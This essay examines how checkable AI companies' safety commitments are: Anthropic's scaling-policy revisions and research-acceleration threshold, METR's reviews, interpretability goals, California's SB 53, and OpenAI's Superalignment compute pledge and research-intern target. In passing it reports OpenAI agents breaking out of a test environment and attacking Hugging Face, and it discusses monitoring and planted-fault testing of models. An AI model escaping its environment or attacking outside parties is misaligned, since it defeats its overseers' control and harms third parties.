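Anthropic (2026) said it revised its policy because its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that it was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

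Anthropic also said that governments had been slow to act and that no company could meet the highest security standards alone. If one developer paused while the rest carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace.

The earlier studies of guidance distinguished vagueness caused by uncertainty from vagueness that protects managers. Ambiguous tests are a good reason to make thresholds less exact, but a weaker reason to give up the promise to pause, because Anthropic says it had treated doubtful cases as if the model had crossed the threshold. The disadvantage of acting alone explains that decision better. Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, but by 2026 it was nearer the levels at which keeping the promise could have hurt it.

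Anthropic says it could instead have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to comply with, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. A company that shades its earnings guidance takes the option Anthropic rejected, keeping an exact target but setting it low enough to meet comfortably.

Anthropic replaced its old promises with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it says are "not hard commitments" but that it will publicly grade itself on. It also began publishing Risk Reports every three to six months, in which it must assess the dangers of its models and disclose any roadmap goals it has missed. Four smaller revisions followed between April and July 2026. According to Anthropic's policy page, version 3.4 took effect on July 8 and was still current in early December.

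### Six targets and the four questions

The table applies the four questions to three promises from 2023 and three goals from the 2026 roadmap. Anthropic's bug bounty pays outsiders who find a jailbreak, which is a way around a model's safeguards.

| Target | What outcome? | By what date? | Who checks? | What follows a miss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause if safeguards are not ready (2023) | Training stops | Whenever a test gives a warning | Anthropic | An internal report to the board |
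| Define level-4 tests (2023) | Written tests | Before training a level-3 model | Anthropic, since outsiders do not know when training starts | An internal report to the board |
| Test models regularly (2023) | Completed tests | Every three months and every fourfold rise in effective compute | Anthropic | An internal report to the board |
| Improve the search for jailbreaks (2026) | Anthropic finds them better than all bug bounty participants together | January 1, 2027 | Anthropic | Disclosure in a Risk Report |
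| "Moonshot" security research (2026) | Projects on unusually strong security | September 15 and 30, 2026 | Anthropic | Disclosure in a Risk Report |
| Policy on the pace of AI development (2026) | A policy framework | January 15, 2027 | Anyone, once Anthropic publishes it | Disclosure in a Risk Report |

The new goals are in some ways easier to check than the old promises. They have calendar dates, while most of the old promises depended on events that only Anthropic could see. Anthropic must also tell the public when it misses a goal, whereas in 2023 it promised only that a staff member would report failures to the board and the Trust. It keeps old versions of the roadmap online, which makes it harder for a goal to disappear as many emissions targets did.

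But the new goals are also less demanding. Anthropic could lose its place among the leading developers if it paused training, while finishing a research project late would cause it some embarrassment. The goals mostly concern work that Anthropic controls, such as building a tool or publishing a proposal. Bozanic and colleagues found that managers similarly give numbers readily for things they control and avoid accountability for outcomes outside their control.

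*Previous goals*, Anthropic's archive of former roadmap items, lists the jailbreak goal as complete on October 6, 2026, twelve weeks early. Anthropic says it built an automated system and ran a comparison to test it. Finishing early may mean that the work went well or that the target was easy, and one goal is not enough to tell which. Like a company that beats its own earnings guidance, Anthropic set the target it beat. It says the target should be "ambitious, yet achievable".

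Anthropic's security research shows how a goal can shift while the work continues. In an update to its roadmap, Anthropic (2026) changed its priorities and wrote that it had become sceptical of isolated computer networks, although it still planned to finish the first phase. By October it had a prototype for another project, which it had renamed from "provable inference" to "inference verification" because it thought the old name suggested too narrow an approach. The change may be sensible engineering, but verification is also easier to achieve than proof, so a reader grading the project has to decide which name to judge it by.

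Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), Anthropic thinks policies to stop companies releasing dangerous models may also need to address how fast AI development proceeds. Anyone will be able to check whether Anthropic publishes the framework on time, but not whether governments pay attention to it.

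### What the critics say

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new policy barely restricts what Anthropic can release. He complains that Anthropic promises to make a good argument that a model is safe, then decides for itself what counts as a good argument. He concludes that the company has "almost no meaningful commitments" about releases, and he doubts that a company that cannot name any red lines is in a good position.

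Anthropic admits in its policy that one developer's view of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's, and recommends that third parties eventually judge all developers' arguments. Until they do, the safety case for a model resembles a qualitative forecast. For example, headings in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) claim that one kind of harm is "low" and that one kind of hidden fault is "very unlikely". A year without such harm or faults would not prove these claims right, because even a serious risk may not materialise within a year.

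The reports have nevertheless revealed information that Anthropic had reasons to keep quiet about. Constantin (2026) recounts in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the August report disclosed an eleven-month gap in those filters. Companies that missed their emissions targets were rarely so open. Mowshowitz admitted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been wrong to doubt the value of the reports, because Anthropic disclosed alarming things that it did not have to. He added that this assumes the company is not leaving out the worst.

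Outside reviewers can test that assumption. The policy requires a full external review when a report covers "highly capable" models and is heavily redacted. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review of any report, though it may be private or cover only some sections. Anthropic was already running trial reviews in February 2026, when its models did not yet require any. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), who work for METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could veto their review. It redacted nothing and they changed no conclusions, and they expect different terms in future. Even an unused veto matters, because readers never see the reviews a company blocks.

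### A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

Version 3.4 sets a threshold for AI research that has begun to accelerate itself. Anthropic will consider it crossed if AI could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if progress accelerates dramatically. The second condition requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" progress at double the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work. It must also be plausible that automation is a large part of the cause and that the trend will lead to even faster progress.

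Double the rate means two years of ordinary progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of computing power and efficiency that each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, the gain over a year would be

9² = 81 times

and not 18 times. This is much more exact than "dramatic acceleration", but it still leaves a lot to judgement, including how to measure the ordinary rate and how to separate the effect of AI from that of extra staff and computing power.

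Anthropic rewrote this part of the policy in April 2026 and again in July. The July version makes clear that steady progress does not count, even if AI is keeping it from slowing down. Anthropic said that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". METR had pointed out one difficulty in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* of the February report, finding that Anthropic's argument overlooked large accelerations short of full automation.

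Anthropic then made a series of statements about whether it had crossed the threshold:

| Date in 2026 | Statement |
|---|---|
| August | The public Risk Report says that AI has accelerated research, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Early November | An amended filing for Anthropic's share sale says that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 9 | The document released with a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, says that this model has probably not met it |
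| November 10 | A second amended filing says that Anthropic has met it |

In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) quotes the last of these, in which Anthropic said it based its decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". He points out that this does not contradict the November 9 statement, which was about a single model.

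### The August report and the factor of 1.97

According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic's central estimate in the August report was a factor of just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which had read a private version of the report, calculated from its figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

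The public statement was therefore consistent with Anthropic's best guess, but it didn't disclose how uncertain that guess was or how close it was to 2. It was like an open-ended earnings forecast that gives only a maximum. Readers who know only that the factor is below 2 cannot tell whether it is 1.2 or 1.97, a difference that matters when the threshold is 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

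METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low. But it judged that the report had understated the acceleration, and found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Since July the policy had counted acceleration that Anthropic expected as well as what it observed, so even in August the company needed only to expect a factor of 2, provided that it met the other conditions.

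METR also spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic measuring how much the improvement of its models had accelerated. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR interviewed staff about fifteen times, examined internal data and took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR used a combined index of test scores to estimate that capabilities had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

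Treating that interval as a rough probability distribution gives about a 40% chance that the true factor was above 2. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, so an honest company could have concluded that it was on either side of the threshold. The exact number makes the threshold look more falsifiable than it is, much as a point forecast can suggest more certainty than the manager has.

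Readers also cannot repeat METR's work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was free to disclose the redactions and list the kinds of evidence removed. On November 6, four days before Anthropic's announcement, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from the public version that the company had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence.

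### Why Anthropic may have been willing to say so

Anthropic acted cautiously by declaring the threshold met before it had observed the full effect. It does not seem to have been avoiding an awkward admission, but by November it had several reasons to be open.

One factor was the share sale, because a company that leaves an important fact out of its prospectus risks lawsuits from investors, and the 1995 safe harbour for forward-looking statements does not cover initial public offerings. Another was that investors may have welcomed the news, as they would not welcome missed earnings guidance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the original filing to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if this fails.

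Crossing the threshold also required little of Anthropic under the new policy. The 2023 policy required a pause if the company reached a new level without the safeguards. Under version 3.4, the company has to carry out plans that were mostly on its roadmap already, and it has to delay development only in the two situations that depend on competitors. It may not have to arrange a full external review unless the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, because the review is automatic only when an individual model has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic did not think its newest model had. The weaker requirements make the policy less of a restraint, but they also give the company less reason to deny that it has reached a threshold.

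### Detecting most model problems by 2027

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company was aiming for interpretability that could reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Interpretability is research into what happens inside a neural network when it produces an answer.

Amodei's aim of reliably finding most of the problems in a model has a date, though "by 2027" could mean the start or the end of that year. The outcome is harder to check because he did not define "reliably" or say what counts as a problem, and nobody can know whether a method finds most of a model's problems without knowing how many there are.

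Researchers could get around this by planting faults. Anthropic could, for example, ask an outside group to hide 100 different faults in a set of models, and aim for its interpretability team to find at least 80 of them by December 31, 2027, with no more than ten false alarms. Meeting this target would not prove that the team could find faults that arise naturally, but outsiders could see whether the team had met it.

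On December 3, 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team would work less on a complete explanation of neural networks, which had proved difficult, and more on safety projects that could be useful within 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into text was going better, and such tools already supported some of Anthropic's monitoring of its deployed models. But Lindsey wrote that they were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

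That assessment suggests that Anthropic had not achieved Amodei's aim a month before 2027 began, but it does not show that Anthropic has missed or abandoned the aim. If the deadline is the end of 2027, the team still has a year. The new priorities may bring the aim closer, because detecting problems does not require a complete explanation of the network. But 18 months from December 2026 is mid-2028, so some of the new work could succeed on schedule and still finish after that deadline.

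Uncertainty explains much of this vagueness. In early 2025 nobody knew which methods would work, and an exact figure might have been as uninformative as a point forecast from a manager who is guessing. But Amodei could have defined how to measure success without knowing how high the score would be.

### Other firms' frameworks

Anthropic's policy is not unusually vague for the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which predates version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, compared several companies' frameworks with practices in high-risk industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The researchers scored each company on each criterion, giving 780 scores in all, and published the quotations and reasoning behind them. The median company scored 18%.

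They also calculated that a company matching the best existing framework on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. This is relevant to motive because uncertainty about AI affects all the leading developers. If one company has written down a clear procedure, its competitors cannot easily blame the state of the science for not having one. But competitors may have fewer staff or different models, and the scores measure how thorough a framework is as well as how specific, so vagueness does not explain the whole gap.

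No company had adopted the practices required for the other 46%. Some of those practices may be impossible for AI at present, because nobody has records for new AI models comparable to the long experience engineers use to estimate how often a valve fails.

Other developers had also made their promises depend on what competitors did before Anthropic released version 3.0. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that whether it adopted its own measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Anthropic therefore moved closer to its competitors in 2026, as many companies did when they gave up quarterly guidance after Coca-Cola did.

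### The legal cost of breaking a published framework

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. Developers may change their frameworks, but they must publish any important change, with their reasons, within 30 days. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

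The fine is small for Anthropic, which had $131 billion on hand according to Mowshowitz's reading of its filing. A public finding that it had broken its own safety rules would probably hurt the company more, especially now that it has outside shareholders who could sue.

The law also gives developers a reason to promise less, because they choose what goes into the framework. Rogers and Van Buskirk found that companies disclosed less after shareholders sued them, and a developer's lawyers might likewise advise it to remove any promise it could break. Anthropic complies with SB 53 through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, so missing a roadmap goal would not by itself break the law, although a misleading statement about the goal might. The company can keep its more ambitious goals public without making them legally binding, but the penalty then does not apply to the targets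 it is most likely to miss.

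## OpenAI's dated targets for safety and for automated research

Anthropic's dated goals are mostly for projects it controls, but OpenAI has set bolder ones. In 2023 it promised a fixed share of its computing power to one of the hardest problems in AI safety and aimed to solve the problem within four years. In 2025 it set dates for building AI systems that can do research. These targets show that AI firms don't always avoid goals that outsiders could see them miss.

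### The promises of July 2023

In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team led by co-founder Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike. The team was to work on getting superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, to follow human intentions, a problem known as alignment. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI set a goal of solving the core technical challenges in four years, by July 2027, and promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over the same period.

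OpenAI called the four-year goal incredibly ambitious and said it might not succeed. In a footnote, it said that solving the problem would include convincing the machine learning and safety community that it had done so. This demanding standard leaves the judgement to outsiders, but OpenAI named no panel or test.

The computing pledge came without such a warning and looks exact, but the 20% refers to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the promised amount stays fixed as the company grows. If OpenAI's computing power triples, that amount is only 20 / 3 ≈ 7% of the new total.

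OpenAI also did not say how it would spread the amount over the four years. A person familiar with the team's work told Kahn (*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, 2024) that the team never found out. The table shows three possibilities this person mentioned, assuming the chips OpenAI had secured could do 100 units of work a year.

| Interpretation | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
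|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Mostly in the last year | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 20 |

Under the most generous interpretation, the researchers get four times as much as they do under the others. Under the last interpretation, nobody could show before the fourth year that OpenAI had broken its promise.

### What the team received

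OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024, ten months after announcing it, when Sutskever and Leike left the company. Goldman (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI would merge the team's work into broader research.

Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it had never received close to 20%. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and its leaders routinely rejected the team's requests for more chips between budgets. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker later reported that the team got about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. It is unclear whether that is a share of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023 or of the larger amount it had later.

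OpenAI could have argued that it had promised the computing power to the problem, not just to one team, and had said that it expected many teams to contribute. But it did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike on social media, thanking him and promising rigorous testing of new models. In the parts of their reply that Kahn quotes, they do not dispute Leike's complaint about computing power. If OpenAI had kept its pledge, it could have answered with a single figure, so its silence is some evidence that it broke the pledge, just as missing guidance often means bad news.

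Only insiders could check whether OpenAI honoured the pledge, and they had reason to keep quiet. Kahn reports that people who left OpenAI had to sign agreements that let the company take back their vested shares if they criticised it. Altman said that he had not known about this clause, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was fixing its paperwork.

OpenAI may have meant the pledge when it made it. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman and staff forced Altman's return. That left the team without the one member who had enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. Either way, the pledge had no yearly schedule, so the team had no agreed amount to hold the company to.

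### Where the four-year aim stands

With seven months left, OpenAI does not seem close to solving the problem. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that Pachocki also expects one of the main safety methods, reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, to become less reliable.

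OpenAI published its own post, *Research acceleration* (2026), on the same day. In it, the company said it did not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI with little human help. The post discussed alignment at several points but did not mention the 2027 deadline. Many companies have similarly stopped mentioning their emissions targets, although OpenAI still has time to report on its 2027 target.

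In 2023, OpenAI's Superalignment team planned to build an automated alignment researcher roughly as capable as a human and then run it on a vast scale. OpenAI now aims to build an automated AI researcher, which it says could also work on alignment. The company still gives a target date for building the researcher but no longer mentions its target date for solving alignment.

Leike has continued this work at Anthropic. He worked on *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a project in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues built AI agents that outperformed human researchers on one open alignment problem, training a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one. The Superalignment team had published a paper on a similar problem in December 2023. The agents' results are progress on one part of alignment, but they are far from convincing the field that the whole problem is solved.

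### The automated research intern

In a livestream on October 28, 2025, OpenAI said it aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, both running on hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Altman warned that "we may totally fail at this goal", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. A reporter at The Information called the dates a "very specific prediction".

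OpenAI set a specific date, but Pachocki clarified what counted as an intern only later. In the livestream, according to The Decoder, he described a system designed to speed up human research significantly. About six months before the deadline, he told MIT Technology Review, as quoted by Hvylya, that he meant a system to which people could delegate tasks "that would take a person a few days".

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI said that it had met the goal "according to our measurements". It now defined an intern as a system that could handle "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. It did not say how often the system had to succeed, how much help people could give it, or whether it ran on hundreds of thousands of chips. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) complains that the company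 set the goal, defined it, measured it and graded itself.

Much of the evidence OpenAI published measured activity. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI agents a day at list prices, and agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Researchers were running more experiments than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. OpenAI acknowledged that such figures are hard to interpret, partly because its computing power had also grown.

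It also used an AI system to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates had generally risen since January, but more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed had needed a person to step in at least once.

### The November figures

On November 18, OpenAI published estimates of how often agents finished delegated tasks without human help. The table gives the figures from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

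| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, and this could matter a great deal. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. Suppose that researchers delegated only these two kinds of work. If the share of monitoring tasks rose from 10% to 40%, the overall success rate would go from

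0.1 × 79% + 0.9 × 25% ≈ 30%

to 47%, with no improvement in the agents. The change may also have gone the other way. OpenAI said in September that researchers were delegating more of the longer and more complex tasks, in which case the agents may have improved more than the table suggests.

A task of "a few days" is much longer than any in the table, and agents succeeded less often as tasks got longer. If OpenAI had promised an intern that could finish half of all three-day tasks alone, these figures suggest it would have missed that target.

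METR has evaluated public models from outside the companies. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing fast but getting harder to measure. OpenAI may well have met the goal as it eventually defined it, since that definition allows human direction and sets no success rate. A reader who expected an intern to work mostly alone could reasonably disagree, and the original announcement does not settle who is right.

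The 46% figure is much more exact than the word "intern", but only OpenAI has the records behind it. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) says that Anthropic instead reports the share of its research work that its model leads under human supervision, so readers cannot compare the two companies. OpenAI has proposed that AI developers publish indicators of this kind, but EconoTimes notes that OpenAI gave no date for its own next update.

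### The researcher due in March 2028

TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* quotes Altman as saying in 2025 that OpenAI wanted to build a true automated researcher "and define what that means". Descriptions since then differ. Hvylya reports that the researcher is supposed to be fully automated and handle problems too large or complex for people. Kahn describes a system that sets its own research questions and needs less human supervision. OpenAI's September post mentions a researcher that works under human supervision. A system could meet OpenAI's September description years before it met the one Hvylya reports.

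OpenAI says it is making strong progress. In August 2026, high-level planning was still a minimal part of its agents' output, and staff interviewed for the November report criticised the agents' research judgement. But The Rundown AI also reports that the same staff credited OpenAI's coding agent with helping to produce key insights for its newest model. For outsiders to be able to judge the result, OpenAI needs to publish one definition, with a required success rate, well before March 2028.

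### The four questions applied to OpenAI

| Target | What outcome? | By what date? | Who checks? | What follows a miss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power for alignment | 20% of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023 | July 2027, with no yearly schedule | OpenAI | No stated penalty |
| Alignment of superintelligence | Solving the core technical challenges | July 2027 | The research community, with no set procedure | No stated penalty |
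| Research intern | Well-defined tasks under human direction, with no success rate | September 2026 | OpenAI | No stated penalty |
| Automated researcher | No settled definition | March 2028 | No named judge | No stated penalty |

When OpenAI set these targets, it was no more evasive about safety than about automated research. The computing pledge is the only target with a number, and the alignment aim is the only one that lets outsiders decide whether it has been met. The difference appeared later, when the company reported in detail on its research goal but, as far as the published record shows, never accounted for the computing power it had pledged.

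### Why the safety targets fared worse

Demand from investors may explain why OpenAI announced its research goals so publicly. It announced them on the day it completed a restructuring that made it easier to raise capital, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028*, and alongside plans to spend about $1.4 trillion on computing. Altman's stated reason was that openness about the goals was in the public interest. The 2023 announcement also addressed people OpenAI wanted to attract, inviting machine learning researchers to apply for jobs. Some managers use exact earnings forecasts to impress, and OpenAI could have had that motive both times, so it does little to explain why the company followed up on one set of targets and not the other.

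Alignment is also harder to measure than research ability. Anyone can check whether an agent has fixed the code, but nobody can yet test whether a method would control a system that does not exist. This is a good explanation for why the state of the four-year aim is uncertain, but it does not apply to the computing pledge, which should have been the easiest of the four to measure. OpenAI clearly keeps detailed records, since it reported in September that the chips allocated to one class of model had fallen by 59.2% in a week. In November it estimated that the working time its researchers put into safety and alignment had risen by 77% between January and September.

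Control over the outcome explains even less. Bozanic and colleagues found that managers give numbers more readily for things they control, and OpenAI's 20% compute pledge fits that pattern. But because OpenAI allocates its own chips, it could have kept this promise more easily than any of the others.

The best explanation is that chips used for alignment are unavailable for new products and models, whereas automated research helps OpenAI build those models faster. The rejected requests for chips and Leike's complaint about products both point to this conflict. OpenAI itself described the demand for chips in September, reporting that after it restricted work on one class of model for security reasons, researchers used more chips on other models, which made up for about 85% of the fall in chip use.

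OpenAI does sometimes delay its own work for safety. In July 2026, it paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. But that pause followed a serious incident that became public, while the shortage of computing power for alignment was not known outside the company until staff began to leave.

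Missing any of the four targets has only minor consequences for OpenAI, so this cannot explain why they fared differently. It does help explain why OpenAI was willing to set them, as it may for companies with emissions targets. OpenAI's critics gained a lasting argument from the 2024 reports, but no contract or law penalized the company for falling short.

OpenAI could still show whether it has met its 20% commitment by publishing how much computing power it had secured by July 2023 and how much it has used for alignment since. Under the smaller interpretations in the earlier table, it promised 20 units in total. If its computing power has since grown tenfold, to 1,000 units a year, 2% of one year's computing would be enough. OpenAI may already have provided that much without announcing it.
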